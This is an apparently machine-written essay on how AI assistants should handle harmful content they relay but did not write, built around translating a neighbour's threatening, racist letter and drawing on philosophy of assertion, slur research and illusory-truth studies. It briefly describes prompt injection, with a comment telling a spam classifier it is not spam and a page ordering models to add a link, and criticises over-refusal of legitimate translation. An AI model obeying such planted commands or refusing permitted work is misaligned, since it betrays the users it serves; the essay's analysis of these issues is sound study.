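# Relaying versus endorsing: how AI models should treat harmful content they pass along but did not write

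## Whose words are these? The situation and the basic terms

People often ask AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to translate, summarize or correct text that someone else wrote. Some of this text contains harmful material, such as slurs, threats, false accusations or instructions for making a weapon. An assistant relays such material when it passes along someone else's words or claims without presenting them as its own. It endorses a claim or attitude when it presents it as its own, openly or by implication. The companies that train assistants have to decide how much this difference should matter. Courts, newspapers and interpreters faced similar problems long before AI companies did.

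A tenant finds a letter from a neighbour under her door. She cannot read the language, but she recognises her name and a word the neighbour has shouted at her on the stairs. She types the letter into an AI assistant and asks for a translation to show the police. The letter contains racial slurs, an accusation that she steals parcels from the hallway, a threat to hurt her if she has not moved out by the end of the month, and an order to tell nobody. A translation that dropped the slurs or softened the threat would be of little use to her, because the police need the wording to judge how serious the threat is and whether racial hatred motivated it.

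She might also want one line quoted for a complaint form, or a summary for her landlord. Both keep the neighbour's meaning, although a summary changes his wording. A request to polish the prose would be stranger, because a better-written threat has no value as evidence and the person most likely to want one is the neighbour. If the tenant, furious, asks for a reply in the same voice, the assistant would have to write new racist threats.

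*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) sorts such tasks by how much of the answer comes from the supplied text. Translating, polishing and summarising depend mainly on that text. Extending it, explaining it or building a story on it draws partly on what the model learned in training, and writing new posts on the same topic draws mostly on what it learned. The scale is useful, but it groups polishing with translation, even though polishing a threat can make it more frightening.

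### How text gets into a model and out again

The letter can also arrive by different routes, or channels. The tenant may paste it into her message, attach a scan, or send the assistant to a web page where the neighbour has posted it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, includes a description of the mechanics. (The main changes that OpenAI lists in its *Model Release Notes* for an August 2026 update concern other matters, such as teenage users and false premises.)

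The input to a model is a conversation, which is a list of messages, each labeled with its source. "System" marks messages from OpenAI, "developer" those from whoever built the application, "user" those from the person typing, "assistant" the model's own replies, and "tool" the output of a program such as a web browser. A pasted letter is part of the user's message, alongside the request. An attached scan enters as a separate piece of data. To read a web page, the model generates a message addressed to the browser, the browser fetches the page, the application adds the result to the conversation as a tool message, and the model runs again on the longer conversation. Software converts all of this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before the model processes it.

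The labels show only roughly who wrote what. OpenAI also uses the user label as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". A tenant who pastes a neighbour's letter under her request may not put quotation marks around it, so the model has to infer where her words stop and the neighbour's begin. The channel also affects whether the user has seen the words before. The tenant already has the letter she pastes, but she may first see the contents of a fetched web page in the assistant's reply.

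A language model produces all of its output in the same way, by continuing text. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), Shanahan and Singler give the example of a model that receives "Once upon a time" and continues with "there was a fierce dragon". The model computes how probable each possible next token is, software samples one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Shanahan's earlier paper, *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), says that the user is in effect asking the model which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human language.

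A model generates quotations the same way. When it quotes the neighbour's sentence from the letter, it generates the words rather than copying them, and the original, earlier in the sequence, makes the right tokens very probable. It can therefore misquote, or soften a threat in translation, without any visible sign. Since a model generates every word of every reply this way, the fact that it generated a slur isn't enough to determine whose slur it is.

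A refusal is also generated text, which the model produces because its training has made such replies likely for requests of that kind. One common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model using people's judgements of sample replies. Developers may add a separate filter that checks the text going in or coming out. A refusal can also be partial, so the tenant might get a translation with the slurs blanked out, or a single sentence telling her that the letter is threatening. Chu and colleagues warn against detecting refusals by stock phrases of apology, because a model sometimes apologises, adds a "but" and supplies the harmful material anyway.

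### Use, mention and the three roles of a speaker

Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the word "bananas". "Bananas have a peel" uses the word to talk about fruit. A sentence about the number of letters in "bananas" mentions it, and so does a report that Dan said "bananas". In the same way, the neighbour uses a slur against the tenant, and the tenant mentions it when she tells the police which word he wrote.

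Quotation marks are an unreliable sign of whether words are being used or mentioned, because people often leave them out in informal writing. A translation usually has none, even when every word reports somebody else's text, because the request to translate already shows whose words they are. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a quotation can also use and mention the same words at once. The tenant does this when she writes that her neighbour wants "her kind" out of the building.

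The distinction between use and mention also does not settle who is responsible for the words. The sociologist Erving Goffman, in *Forms of Talk* (1981), divides the everyday notion of a speaker into three roles. The animator physically produces the words. The author chose the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the person whose position the words establish, and who is committed to them. In casual conversation one person usually fills all three roles. Goodwin and Goodwin, in *Participation* (2004), describe a case where three different people fill them: a press secretary speaks, a speech writer wrote the text, and the head of state is responsible for it. Goffman's own examples include a person reading a deposition aloud and a simultaneous interpreter, both of whom speak openly in someone else's words.

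Goffman also explains why a translation needs no preface. If a listener asks what somebody said, a person can answer just "Shut the window", and the listener will take it as a report. In the same way, "I" in the translated letter means the neighbour.

An animator can still take a stance toward the words they voice. Goffman describes someone who has been told to shut the window once too often and mockingly repeats the order in a strident pitch. In *Interactive Footing*, Goodwin (2007) analyses a story that Ann tells about her husband, Don. She voices a phrase he composed and takes a stance toward what he did with it. An assistant has no tone of voice, but it can do something similar through framing, meaning the context, criticism, warning or approval it adds around relayed words.

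In each of the tenant's requests the assistant is the animator. The other two roles move around.

| Request | Who composed the words | Whose position they express |
|---|---|---|
| Quote one line | The neighbour | The neighbour's |
| Translate the letter | The neighbour, with the assistant choosing words in the new language | The neighbour's |
| Summarise the letter | The assistant | The neighbour's, if the summary attributes the claims to him |
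| Polish the prose | The neighbour and the assistant | That of whoever sends the polished version |
| Write a reply in the same voice | The assistant | The tenant's, if she sends it |
| Judge whether the accusation about the parcels is true | The assistant | The assistant's |

One could object to the last row, because a program may not hold positions the way a person does. O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026), in *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, apply Goffman's roles to academic writing and conclude that AI can do much of the composing but the principal must remain human. That works for a journal article, which a named scholar adopts and submits, but less well when the tenant asks a question and reads the answer, because no other person has adopted that answer and she will take it as the assistant's own. Anthropic accepts that its model can speak for itself. Its *Claude's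 Constitution* (2026) applies honesty norms to sincere assertions, meaning first-person statements that put a claim forward as true, and exempts performative ones, which both sides know do not express the model's own view. Philosophers disagree about what makes an utterance an assertion.

Anthropic uses "principal" differently, to mean the parties whose instructions Claude acts on. When Claude interprets between two people, the one who asked for the interpreting is Claude's principal and the other is not. In Goffman's sense, each person is the principal of their own remarks.

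Editing can also shift the roles. O'Driscoll and McGreal cite a lecture the historian Rutger Bregman gave for the BBC in 2025. On legal advice, the BBC cut a phrase about a corrupt president before the broadcast. They argue that this made the BBC a joint principal of the version listeners heard. An assistant that silently removes the slurs from the tenant's letter is in a comparable position. The police would read a milder letter than the one the neighbour wrote, and the assistant and the company that trained it would be partly responsible for that version.

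### Relaying, endorsing and obeying

A model can also obey the order at the end of the letter, treating it as addressed to itself and leaving the threat out of the translation. This differs from relaying the order, which means translating it along with the rest, and from endorsing it, which means telling the tenant in the model's own voice that keeping quiet would be wise.

People plant commands in text that they expect an AI model to process, a practice called prompt injection. OpenAI gives the example of a spam classifier that receives a comment advertising a cryptocurrency, with a note to any language model that the comment is definitely not spam. The classifier should still label the comment as spam. In another example, a web page contains a command for visiting models to add a certain link to their replies. A model that complied would be obeying the command without endorsing anything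 on the page. A model can also endorse a page's false claim by repeating it as fact, while ignoring every command on the page.

Both companies tell their models to treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information that has no authority by default. A user can give such instructions authority. A programmer does this implicitly by asking a coding assistant to work in a project with its own instruction file, but the tenant has not done it for the neighbour's letter.

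### Two opposite errors

An assistant can fail the tenant by refusing to translate. If its rules allow the translation, the refusal is an over-refusal, and she goes to the police with a page she cannot explain. Gligorić and colleagues point out that journalists, teachers, courts, people giving personal testimony and people answering hateful posts online also need to repeat harmful language. A system that mistakes mentioning such language for using it silences some of the people it already hurts most.

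Chu and colleagues see the greater danger in models that continue an innocent task after finding harmful material in it. They argue that a moral person would stop and report the material, and that a model should do the same. They cite the code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters, which they say requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest. They tested nine models on 1,357 harmful texts, combining each text with nine ordinary tasks. When the task was translation, the models gave a harmful response for 51% of the texts on average.

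Chu and colleagues' argument is persuasive for their lead example, weapon instructions, which work as well in one language as in another. But it fits the tenant's case badly. She needs the translation to report the threat, so a model that stopped translating would block the report they want someone to make. Their figure does not separate the two situations either. They scored replies mainly with an automatic moderation tool, which is likely to rate a faithful translation of a hateful text as hateful, whatever the reason for the request.

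Yet the reason matters, because the neighbour could make the same request, pasting in his own letter and asking for a version that the tenant can read. The correct translation might match hers word for word, but the assistant would be helping to deliver a threat. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that an assistant can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation, what they intend or how they will use the reply. The tenant's request differs from the neighbour's mainly in that she mentions the police, which the assistant cannot verify.

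The opposite error is to present relayed content as the model's own, which can happen through the omission of a single phrase. A summary for the landlord should record that the neighbour accuses the tenant of stealing parcels. If the assistant leaves out the attribution, the words that identify whose claim it is, it asserts that she steals parcels, and the landlord may take this for an independent finding. The tenant, who asked for help with a threatening letter, now has to rebut one of the letter's claims in a summary she gave the landlord herself.

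## When passing words along amounts to asserting them

Philosophers have spent more than a century trying to define assertion, the act of claiming that something is so, and can therefore say fairly precisely what changes when a summary loses its attribution.

### What a speaker takes on by asserting

The German logician Gottlob Frege separated the content of a sentence from the force with which someone utters it. A person who says "If the tenant steals parcels, the landlord can evict her" utters the words "the tenant steals parcels" without asserting that she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives a similar example about rain, and cites the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who observed that people can affirm, deny, doubt or ask about the same proposition. Relaying depends on this separation, because a writer can report the whole accusation without claiming that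 the tenant steals parcels.

According to Neri Marsili's *The definition of assertion* (2024), a speaker asserts a proposition when she utters an expression with that content, presents the content as true by doing so, and commits herself to it. Commitment has two parts. Accountability means other people may criticise her if the proposition turns out to be false. Discursive responsibility means they may expect an answer when they ask "Is that true?" She can answer by giving reasons, pointing to someone whose word she relied on, or taking the claim back.

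Accountability and discursive responsibility usually go together, but Marsili shows that they can separate. At a work dinner, a man says he bets that two absent colleagues are in bed together. If someone asks how he knows, he can reply that he was only guessing. His colleagues may still blame him if they learn that he never invited one of them and had asked the other to stay late at the office. The opposite happens in competitive debating. A speaker who argues, like Jonathan Swift, that eating children is commendable has to defend her claims, but nobody may blame her for their being false. Neither speaker asserts anything. The condition that a speaker must present something as true answers an objection from the philosopher Peter Pagin. A person who says "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed" accepts all the responsibilities, yet has not quite claimed that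 Socrates never existed.

A speaker can assert something without believing it, under coercion, or on someone else's word. In an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a teacher who believes in creationism tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, because she recognises that the evidence favours it. She asserts this even though she is passing on what biologists think and doesn't believe it herself. Marsili treats Galileo's forced statement that the Sun goes round the Earth as an assertion with a good excuse. If someone says "She steals parcels" and, when challenged, replies that the neighbour told him, he has still asserted it and is trying to pass on the burden of defending it.

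Speakers can cancel their commitment to the truth of what they say with something the audience can recognise at the time, such as an "if", an "I guess", a theatre stage or the words "the neighbour says". No such sign is foolproof. Donald Davidson argued that no conventional mark could guarantee that an utterance is an assertion, because actors and jokers would use it too.

Attribution also changes what a speaker needs evidence for. Timothy Williamson holds that people should assert only what they know, while other philosophers ask only for good justification. Experiments have supported both views. John Turri described a woman whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex, and most participants answered that she should not tell a guest she owns one. When Markus Kneer asked instead whether it was permissible or appropriate to say such false but well-supported things, most participants said it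 was. An assistant with only the letter as evidence meets either standard if it writes "the neighbour accuses her of stealing parcels", but neither if it writes "she steals parcels".

### One accusation in six forms

Suppose the neighbour's accusation reads, in English, "You steal our parcels like the rat you are." An assistant could relay it in any of these ways.

| Form | Example | What the relayer vouches for |
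|---|---|---|
| Direct quotation | The neighbour wrote: "You steal our parcels like the rat you are." | That he wrote these words |
| Indirect report | The neighbour wrote that the tenant steals parcels. | That he made this claim, in whatever words |
| Mixed quotation | The neighbour wrote that the tenant steals parcels "like the rat" she is. | The gist of the claim, and the exact words inside the marks |
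| Summary | The neighbour accuses the tenant of theft and threatens to hurt her. | The gist of the letter, and that nothing more important is missing |
| Translation | You steal our parcels like the rat you are. | That the English matches the original in meaning and tone |
| Unattributed paraphrase | The tenant has been stealing parcels from the hallway. | That she has been stealing them |

Marsili explains in *Retweeting* that a person who quotes someone is asserting that the other person said those words. If she says that Jenny said "The restaurant opens at 5 pm", her statement is false if Jenny never said it, whatever time the restaurant opens. A quotation only has to resemble the original in the ways that matter, so nobody expects a speaker to imitate Jenny's accent or a writer to reproduce her handwriting. The quoted words on the tenant's complaint form are already a translation, so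 readers can infer less about the original wording than quotation marks would normally allow, and the form should include a note about this.

An indirect report leaves the choice of words to the reporter. In Marsili's example, Jenny says "restaurant" and the person reporting her says "trattoria". This freedom causes trouble with abusive language. If an assistant writes that the neighbour is angry about the rat upstairs, a reader can't tell whether the assistant or the neighbour chose the word "rat". Mixed quotation solves this by putting quotation marks around the neighbour's words, but it also makes it easy to misrepresent a sentence by quoting only two or three words of it.

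Translation is the exception because its attribution comes only from the tenant's request. Once someone copies the translation into another message, the request no longer accompanies it, and a new reader may take the words for the sender's own. An unattributed paraphrase reaches the landlord without any such request, in the form of an ordinary assertion.

### How endorsement gets past an attribution

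Marsili's definition covers only what a speaker puts into words. People also commit themselves to what they imply or take for granted, so someone relaying a claim can endorse it without asserting it, even in a sentence that names the source.

The choice of verb is often enough to turn a relayed claim into an asserted one. "The neighbour revealed that the tenant steals parcels" attributes the claim to him and also treats it as a fact. Linguists call what a sentence takes for granted its presupposition, and they test for it by negating the sentence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, "Martha regrets drinking John's home brew", Martha drank it whether or not she regrets it. "The neighbour did not reveal that the tenant steals parcels" still suggests that she does, whereas "the neighbour did not claim that the tenant steals parcels" leaves it open. "Admitted" works like "revealed". A landlord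 who reads that the tenant "has not admitted taking the parcels" will think that she took them. "Wrote" and "said" are safer, and so is "claimed", although it can hint that the writer doubts the claim.

Even the word "as" can express agreement. Marsili contrasts "Jenny said the restaurant opens at 5" with "As Jenny said, the restaurant opens at 5", in which the speaker sides with Jenny. A speaker who laughs while repeating Jenny's words may be signalling disagreement. In writing, scare quotes can do the same. If a summary puts the tenant's "explanation" in scare quotes but not the neighbour's concerns, its writer has taken the neighbour's side without misreporting anybody. An approving introduction has a similar effect, for instance if the assistant calls the letter frank and detailed before listing its accusations.

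Selective quotation can mislead because, as the philosopher Paul Grice pointed out, people assume a cooperative speaker will give as much information as the conversation needs. If someone asks where John spends the summer and hears "Somewhere in Canada", she will infer that the speaker doesn't know where in Canada. A landlord who asks what is in the letter, and reads only about parcels, will infer that it is a complaint about theft and won't suspect that it contains a threat. Anthropic rules this out for Claude, which must not create false impressions through selective emphasis, misleading implication or technically true statements. The rule applies equally to relayed material, because the landlord ends up with a false belief about the letter.

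Attribution can also become unclear partway through a text. Consider a summary that begins "The neighbour writes that the tenant steals parcels" and continues "She takes them from the hallway in the mornings. Other residents have noticed." English grammar does not show whether the later sentences continue the neighbour's report or might be the assistant's own findings. German can mark each of them as reported speech through the verb form, so someone translating such a passage into English has to add a few extra instances of "he writes" to keep the attribution clear.

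### Slurs inside quotation marks

An assistant can avoid endorsing a claim by attributing it to someone else. Attribution is less effective for the neighbour's slurs, because much of the harm in a slur does not come from any claim.

Most philosophers who write about slurs have thought that slurs communicate something offensive about the people they target. Anderson and Lepore (2013), in *What Did You Call Me?*, reject this. *Offending by mentioning* discusses their argument, which is that slurs still offend inside quotation marks. Quotation normally suspends a word's meaning, so if a slur's offensiveness lay in its meaning, quotation should remove it. Anderson and Lepore conclude that slurs offend because they are prohibited words, and quoting one still breaks the prohibition.

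Lepore continues to argue that a slur's offence does not come from its meaning. In *Inflammatory Language*, he avoids printing real slurs by using "mudblood", the insult in the Harry Potter books for wizards born to non-wizard parents. He argues that a slur still offends after an "if" or in an indirect report, even though both devices cancel an assertion, so offence and assertion must depend on different things. Lepore and the philosopher Una Stojnić now attribute the offence to the slur's articulation, the mere act of producing it. In *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, Antony (2025) replies that articulating a slur offends because listeners recognise a particular word. She argues that her account also better explains mishearings, mispronunciations, and words that become slurs or stop being slurs over time.

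Philosophers who locate a slur's offence in its meaning have a good reply about quotation, which is that a quoted word can still bring its meaning to mind. "'Aristotle' is the English version of a Greek name" is about a name, but most readers will still think of the philosopher. These philosophers add that a slur usually offends less when quoted, for example in a dictionary entry that labels it as a slur. This is hard to explain on the prohibition theory, since the word seems just as forbidden when quoted as when used.

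They also distinguish offending people from derogating them, which means degrading them as a group. A racist who uses a slur in a speech to fellow racists may offend nobody in the room, but he derogates the people he is talking about and encourages his audience to despise them. On this view, quotation normally removes the derogation but may leave some of the offence. But a person can still insult someone by reciting the history of a slur to their face in a provocative tone.

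The distinction between offence and derogation fits the tenant's letter well. A faithful translation may distress her or the police officer who reads it, but the assistant does not degrade her by producing it. Both sides of the debate are more confident than the evidence warrants, though. They rely heavily on their own reactions to example sentences, but how much quotation reduces the offence should be tested by experiment.

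In *Retweeting*, Marsili notes that people can justly treat a slur in an indirect report, such as "John told me that you are a…", as hate speech in its own right. The reporter chooses the words of an indirect report, so a listener has some reason to think the slur is the reporter's own. If a translation or complaint form needs the slur, the assistant should quote it directly.

### Repeating without comment

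An assistant often relays material without framing it, as when it gives only a translation or a passage pasted from a web page. Philosophers have studied the nearest human equivalent, the uncommented retweet, in which a user of Twitter (now X) reposts someone else's message without adding anything.

Marsili's main example is from October 2019, when Donald Trump retweeted a stranger's claim that only Democrats were interfering in American elections. Most people would assume that Trump agreed. Marsili gives two reasons to reject the theory that retweeting simply means agreeing. If it did, "I retweeted it, but I don't agree" would be as absurd as "I agree that peas are legumes, but I don't believe it". It isn't absurd, and many journalists state in their profiles that their retweets are not endorsements. Also, much of what people retweet, such as a photograph of a kitten, is neither true nor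 false, so nobody can agree with it. In the Prindle Institute's *Retweets, Endorsements, and Indirect Speech Acts*, someone tweets a promise to clean their partner's house every day in August, and a stranger who retweets it has not made that promise.

Marsili concludes that retweeting is more like quoting, and even more like pointing. A person who points at a cinema billboard while her friends are deciding what to do that evening shows them what is on without saying anything. Scott (2021), in *The pragmatics of rebroadcasting content on Twitter*, likewise treats reposting as showing content and attributing it to someone else. Other philosophers doubt that sharing is necessarily a communicative act, and compare it to copying and distributing printed matter.

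A retweeter can still be at fault. People who are shown something wonder why it is worth looking at, and if it is information, the most likely reason is that the person sharing it thinks it is true. In Marsili's view, someone who retweets a claim she knows is false, hoping her followers will believe it, has misled them without lying. German courts ask a related question when they decide whether a publisher has adopted another person's statement as its own.

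Retweeting also takes only two clicks, and Marsili cites a finding that retweets already made up over a quarter of the material on Twitter in 2014. *How online misinformation works* (Marsili 2025) counts reposting among the features of online life that have changed speakers' reputational reasons for telling the truth.

The same reasoning shows when an assistant's silence amounts to endorsement. When the tenant asks for a translation, she knows the assistant is showing her the accusation because she asked for it, so she has no reason to infer that the assistant believes it. Suppose instead that the landlord asks an assistant whether the tenant steals parcels, and it finds the neighbour's post on a residents' web page and replies, "According to a neighbour, she has been taking them from the hallway." The quotation makes sense as an answer only if it bears on whether she steals, so he will take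 the assistant to be suggesting that she does. Similarly, in Marsili's restaurant example, if friends are deciding when to eat, "Jenny said it opens at 5" implies that it opens at 5.

Attributing a claim therefore fully protects the relayer only when the question was about the source. When the question was about the facts, an assistant with no grounds for the claim also needs to say so, for instance by telling the landlord that it found one accusation and nothing to support it. This matters more when the assistant chose the source itself, as it does in a web search, because choosing a source suggests that it is worth consulting. An assistant can also misquote the source, so it is responsible for accuracy in a way that a retweeter is not, since a retweet copies the original automatically.

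### Whether a model can assert anything

So far we have assumed that the assistant could assert the accusation by leaving out a phrase. Some philosophers think it cannot assert anything.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an asserter's outputs must have the function of describing things, and that the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. They include the second requirement because they see assertion as a social practice governed by norms. A model that has only learned to continue text does not meet the first requirement. Further training for correctness, or for "groundedness" (keeping to supplied sources), may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn hold that such a model still cannot assert because it is not open to sanction.

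Anonymous internet posters also escape sanction, but Marsili argues in *The definition of assertion* that they still assert, because others would be entitled to blame them if they found out who they were. This argument doesn't extend to a model, because a search for the person behind its sentence ends with a company whose employees never saw the sentence. Developers do penalise false answers during training, but this adjusts the program before the tenant ever uses it, and she has no way to sanction the assistant for what it told her.

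Today's assistants can meet the other half of Marsili's commitment fairly well. If the tenant asks how it knows something, an assistant can give reasons, name a source or withdraw the claim. Its position is roughly that of the competitive debater, whom others may ask to defend a claim but may not blame. *Upholding Epistemic Agency* (2026) would build on this ability. It proposes that in high-stakes matters an AI system should assert only what it can support with grounds that people can publicly contest, however confident it is.

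Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, is more willing to count machines as speakers. Nickel argued that older programs, which assembled messages from data, already qualified as speakers to a substantial degree. They could compose original messages, which makes them authors in Goffman's terms, and could at least simulate the force that makes an utterance a claim or a request. Nickel left open who is ultimately responsible for what they produce, and therefore who fills Goffman's role of principal.

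*What Might Machines Mean?* (2022) proposes that an artificial speaker characteristically acts as a proxy for a human principal, performing speech acts on behalf of the people who created it, much as a spokesperson does for an employer. This account fits a recorded announcement well, because its author knew what it would contain, but it fits the tenant's letter poorly. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic has a view about the parcels, and it would be strange to hold that either company had accused the tenant of theft. Butlin and Viebahn also consider people who use AI systems to generate proxy assertions for themselves. That suits a user who reads a draft and sends it as her own. Applied without care, though, it would mean that the tenant asserted that she is a thief when she forwarded the faulty summary to her landlord.

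The proxy view may need something weaker than a belief about each sentence. A company that offers its product as a source of answers invites people to rely on those answers, and it could owe people something when an answer is wrong, whether or not it asserted the answer. The landlord believes what he reads without first asking whether anyone asserted it, so the attribution matters even if Butlin and Viebahn are right that no one did.

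### Sincere and performative assertion in Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's honesty rules apply to Claude's sincere assertions but not its performative ones. Anthropic's examples of performative speech are brainstorming, listing counterarguments, writing a persuasive essay and playing a role. The examples don't include translation or summary, and neither is clearly sincere or performative.

When Claude translates a neighbour's threatening letter into English for a tenant, it implicitly and sincerely claims that this is what the letter means. The translation looks performative because the tenant knows that Claude is not threatening her, but unlike a persuasive essay, it has an original that it could misrepresent. If Claude softened the threat without telling her, no sentence in the translation would be a lie in Claude's own voice, but she would come away with a false belief about how much danger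 she is in. Anthropic's rule against deception forbids this, provided that one applies it to the translation as a whole and does not excuse each sentence as performative.

An attributed summary is simpler because a sentence like "The neighbour accuses the tenant of theft" is a sincere first-person statement about what the letter says, and it is true or false like any other statement.

The closest guidance on summaries that leave out the attribution is a separate passage about tarot. If a user asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain the meaning without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. The context makes clear that Claude is answering within the practice of tarot reading, and the user can always ask what Claude thinks of tarot itself. Similarly, if the tenant asks what the neighbour accuses her of, "stealing parcels" is an honest answer, and adding "he alleges" would tell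 her nothing new.

The comparison fails once she forwards the answer. The landlord has not seen the question that made the short answer clear, and he cannot ask Claude whether it believes the accusation. Claude should therefore state the source of a claim in any summary it expects someone else to read.

Anthropic urges more care when answering within a framework could hurt someone, as with alternative medicine, but it attributes this to Claude's principles about avoiding harm. The honesty rules cover only Claude's own assertions, so they give Claude no reason to refuse a neighbour who wants his threat translated accurately for a tenant to read.

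## Which harms remain when the words are someone else's

An assistant that accurately translates the neighbour's letter does not itself accuse or insult the tenant, but the slurs, the accusation and the threat still reach whoever reads the translation and can hurt someone. Attribution and critical framing protect people well from some of these harms and poorly from others.

| Harm | Example | How far attribution and framing remove it |
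|---|---|---|
| False belief | The landlord comes to think that the tenant steals parcels | They reduce it, most of all when they give a reason for doubt |
| Insult and degradation | The tenant reads the slurs | Partly |
| Damage to a named person's reputation | The landlord thinks worse of the tenant without quite believing the neighbour | Little |
| Recruitment and imitation | Another resident copies the letter to drive out a family he dislikes | It depends on the framing and the reader |
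| Usable instructions | Someone follows a page, enclosed with the letter, on opening the tenant's lock | Not at all |

### Repetition and belief

People tend to believe a statement more readily if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read statements that they are unlikely to know are true or false, and later rate the truth of a list that mixes those statements with new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 such studies with a total of 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which is often a sign that weak results went unpublished. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues found that people rated repeated statements 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones, a small effect.

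The effect of repetition on how true a statement seems also lasts. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people and found the effect immediately and after a day, a week and a month. Overall, repeated statements had an average truth rating of 4.52, compared with 4.14 for new ones. An assistant may not avoid the effect by paraphrasing. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between statements repeated word for word and paraphrased ones, though only 16 of their 366 results involved paraphrase.

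Seeing a false claim can make it more believable later, even when it carries a warning label. Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, showed 949 people six true and six invented news headlines, laid out like Facebook posts. For half of the participants, the invented headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". After about a minute of other questions, everyone rated the accuracy of these headlines and twelve new ones on a scale from 1 to 4. Invented headlines averaged 1.77 if people had seen them before and 1.65 if they had not. The gap was nearly as large with the tag (0.23 standard deviations) as without it (0.26). People who saw the tag were more sceptical of invented headlines, but about equally so for new invented headlines that had never carried it.

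The effect was modest. On that scale 2 means "not very accurate", so most participants still disbelieved the invented headlines, although the number who on balance accepted them rose from 38 to 73. In another of the experiments, earlier exposure did not make absurd statements such as "The earth is a perfect square" more believable. The accusation that the neighbour stole parcels is not absurd, so repetition can make it more believable.

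"Disputed" is also a weak label, since a disputed claim may be true. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, used the word "FALSE" with a red cross, and chose claims that hardly anyone had heard before. Assistants often relay unfamiliar claims too, since they may be the first to tell someone about an accusation. In the second of three experiments, with 939 participants, people who had never seen the false claims gave them an average belief rating of 4.29. People who had seen the claims without a label a week earlier averaged 5.06. Those who saw them marked false averaged 2.37 straight afterwards and 3.99 a week later, which was no longer reliably different from the rating by people who had never seen the claims.

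Most of the label's benefit therefore wore off within a week, but readers ended up no more misinformed than if they had never heard the claim. The first experiment found a small increase in false reasoning after a correction, but the second did not reproduce it. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* also reports that corrections rarely backfire. The one possible exception was when participants had reason to distrust a correction. Their written answers suggested it had strengthened the false belief, although their ratings did not.

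More informative signals seem to work better. Ye and colleagues found that when people saw some sign at the first encounter that a statement was false, they later rated it, on average, slightly *less* true than new statements. Signs that worked included telling people that a source was unreliable, putting "it is unlikely that" before the claim, and correcting it afterwards. Bare labels had no reliable effect, although that finding rests on only five results, and general warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. An assistant would probably do better to attach its doubts to the particular accusation than to open with a disclaimer about the whole letter.

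It may also help for a model to raise the question of evidence as soon as it relays a claim. Repetition raised belief by only 0.10 standard deviations when participants had judged a statement's truth on first reading it, compared with 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* describes an experiment by Brashier and colleagues with the same pattern, in which people later believed statements more if they had first rated them for interest, but not if they had rated them for truth. This protection seems to fade after about two days.

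Few of these experiments come close to plain attribution. In the closest, a 1992 experiment that Pennycook and colleagues describe, Begg and colleagues attributed statements to men or women and told participants that everyone of one sex was lying. Participants still rated the liars' statements as more accurate than new ones. "The neighbour writes that she steals parcels" gives the landlord even less reason for doubt, because it does not tell him that the neighbour is unreliable. An assistant that does not know whether the accusation is true cannot honestly mark it false, but it can add that the letter offers no evidence.

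### Insult and reputation

*Slurs in quarantine* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues, 2024) compared how offensive people found Italian slurs and ordinary insults when a speaker used them and when someone reported them in direct, mixed or indirect speech. Every kind of report made the words less offensive, but none made them inoffensive. Slurs, unlike ordinary insults, were more offensive in indirect reports than in direct quotations. Cepollaro and colleagues suggest that speakers put quotation marks around a slur to dissociate themselves from it. These findings support the advice to quote a slur directly if a document needs it at all.

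An earlier study, Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi's *How bad is it to report a slur?* (2019), also found that indirect reports reduce the offence without removing it. The paper presents this as evidence against Anderson and Lepore's prohibition theory.

The offence that remains is not always the relayer's fault. *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances* (2024) distinguishes affective offence, an emotional reaction that any utterance of a slur can cause, from moral offence. Direct quotation can still give rise to moral offence, but on this account that is because the quoted person used the slur. The paper describes a Wisconsin school district that overlooked this difference when it fired a Black security guard under a zero-tolerance policy. He had said a racial slur while telling a student not to call him that. An assistant that refuses to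 translate the tenant's letter because it contains slurs makes a similar mistake. It can translate the letter in full, which keeps the evidence intact, and reduce the shock by warning her that it contains racial abuse.

Attributing a claim to its source does less to protect the reputation of the person it describes. Baum and Abdel Rahman (2020), in *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility*, showed 30 people in Germany the faces of 24 strangers on what looked like the websites of well-known news outlets, half on sites that Germans tend to trust and half on sites they tend to distrust. The headline beside each face described something good, bad or neutral that the person had supposedly done. Participants later saw the faces alone and judged how positive or negative each person was. Headlines about bad acts lowered these judgements about as much when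 they came from a distrusted outlet as from a trusted one.

This experiment was small, and its instructions may have exaggerated the result, because participants had to judge the strangers by what they had read and were not told to consider the source. A landlord deciding whether to renew a lease has more reason to be careful. But he can harm the tenant even without believing the neighbour, for instance by choosing an applicant whom nobody has accused. Under defamation law, naming the source of an accusation often does little to protect the person who repeats it. For an assistant, leaving out the tenant's name, or the accusation itself, when the reader doesn't need it is a more effective precaution than naming the source.

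### Recruitment and usable instructions

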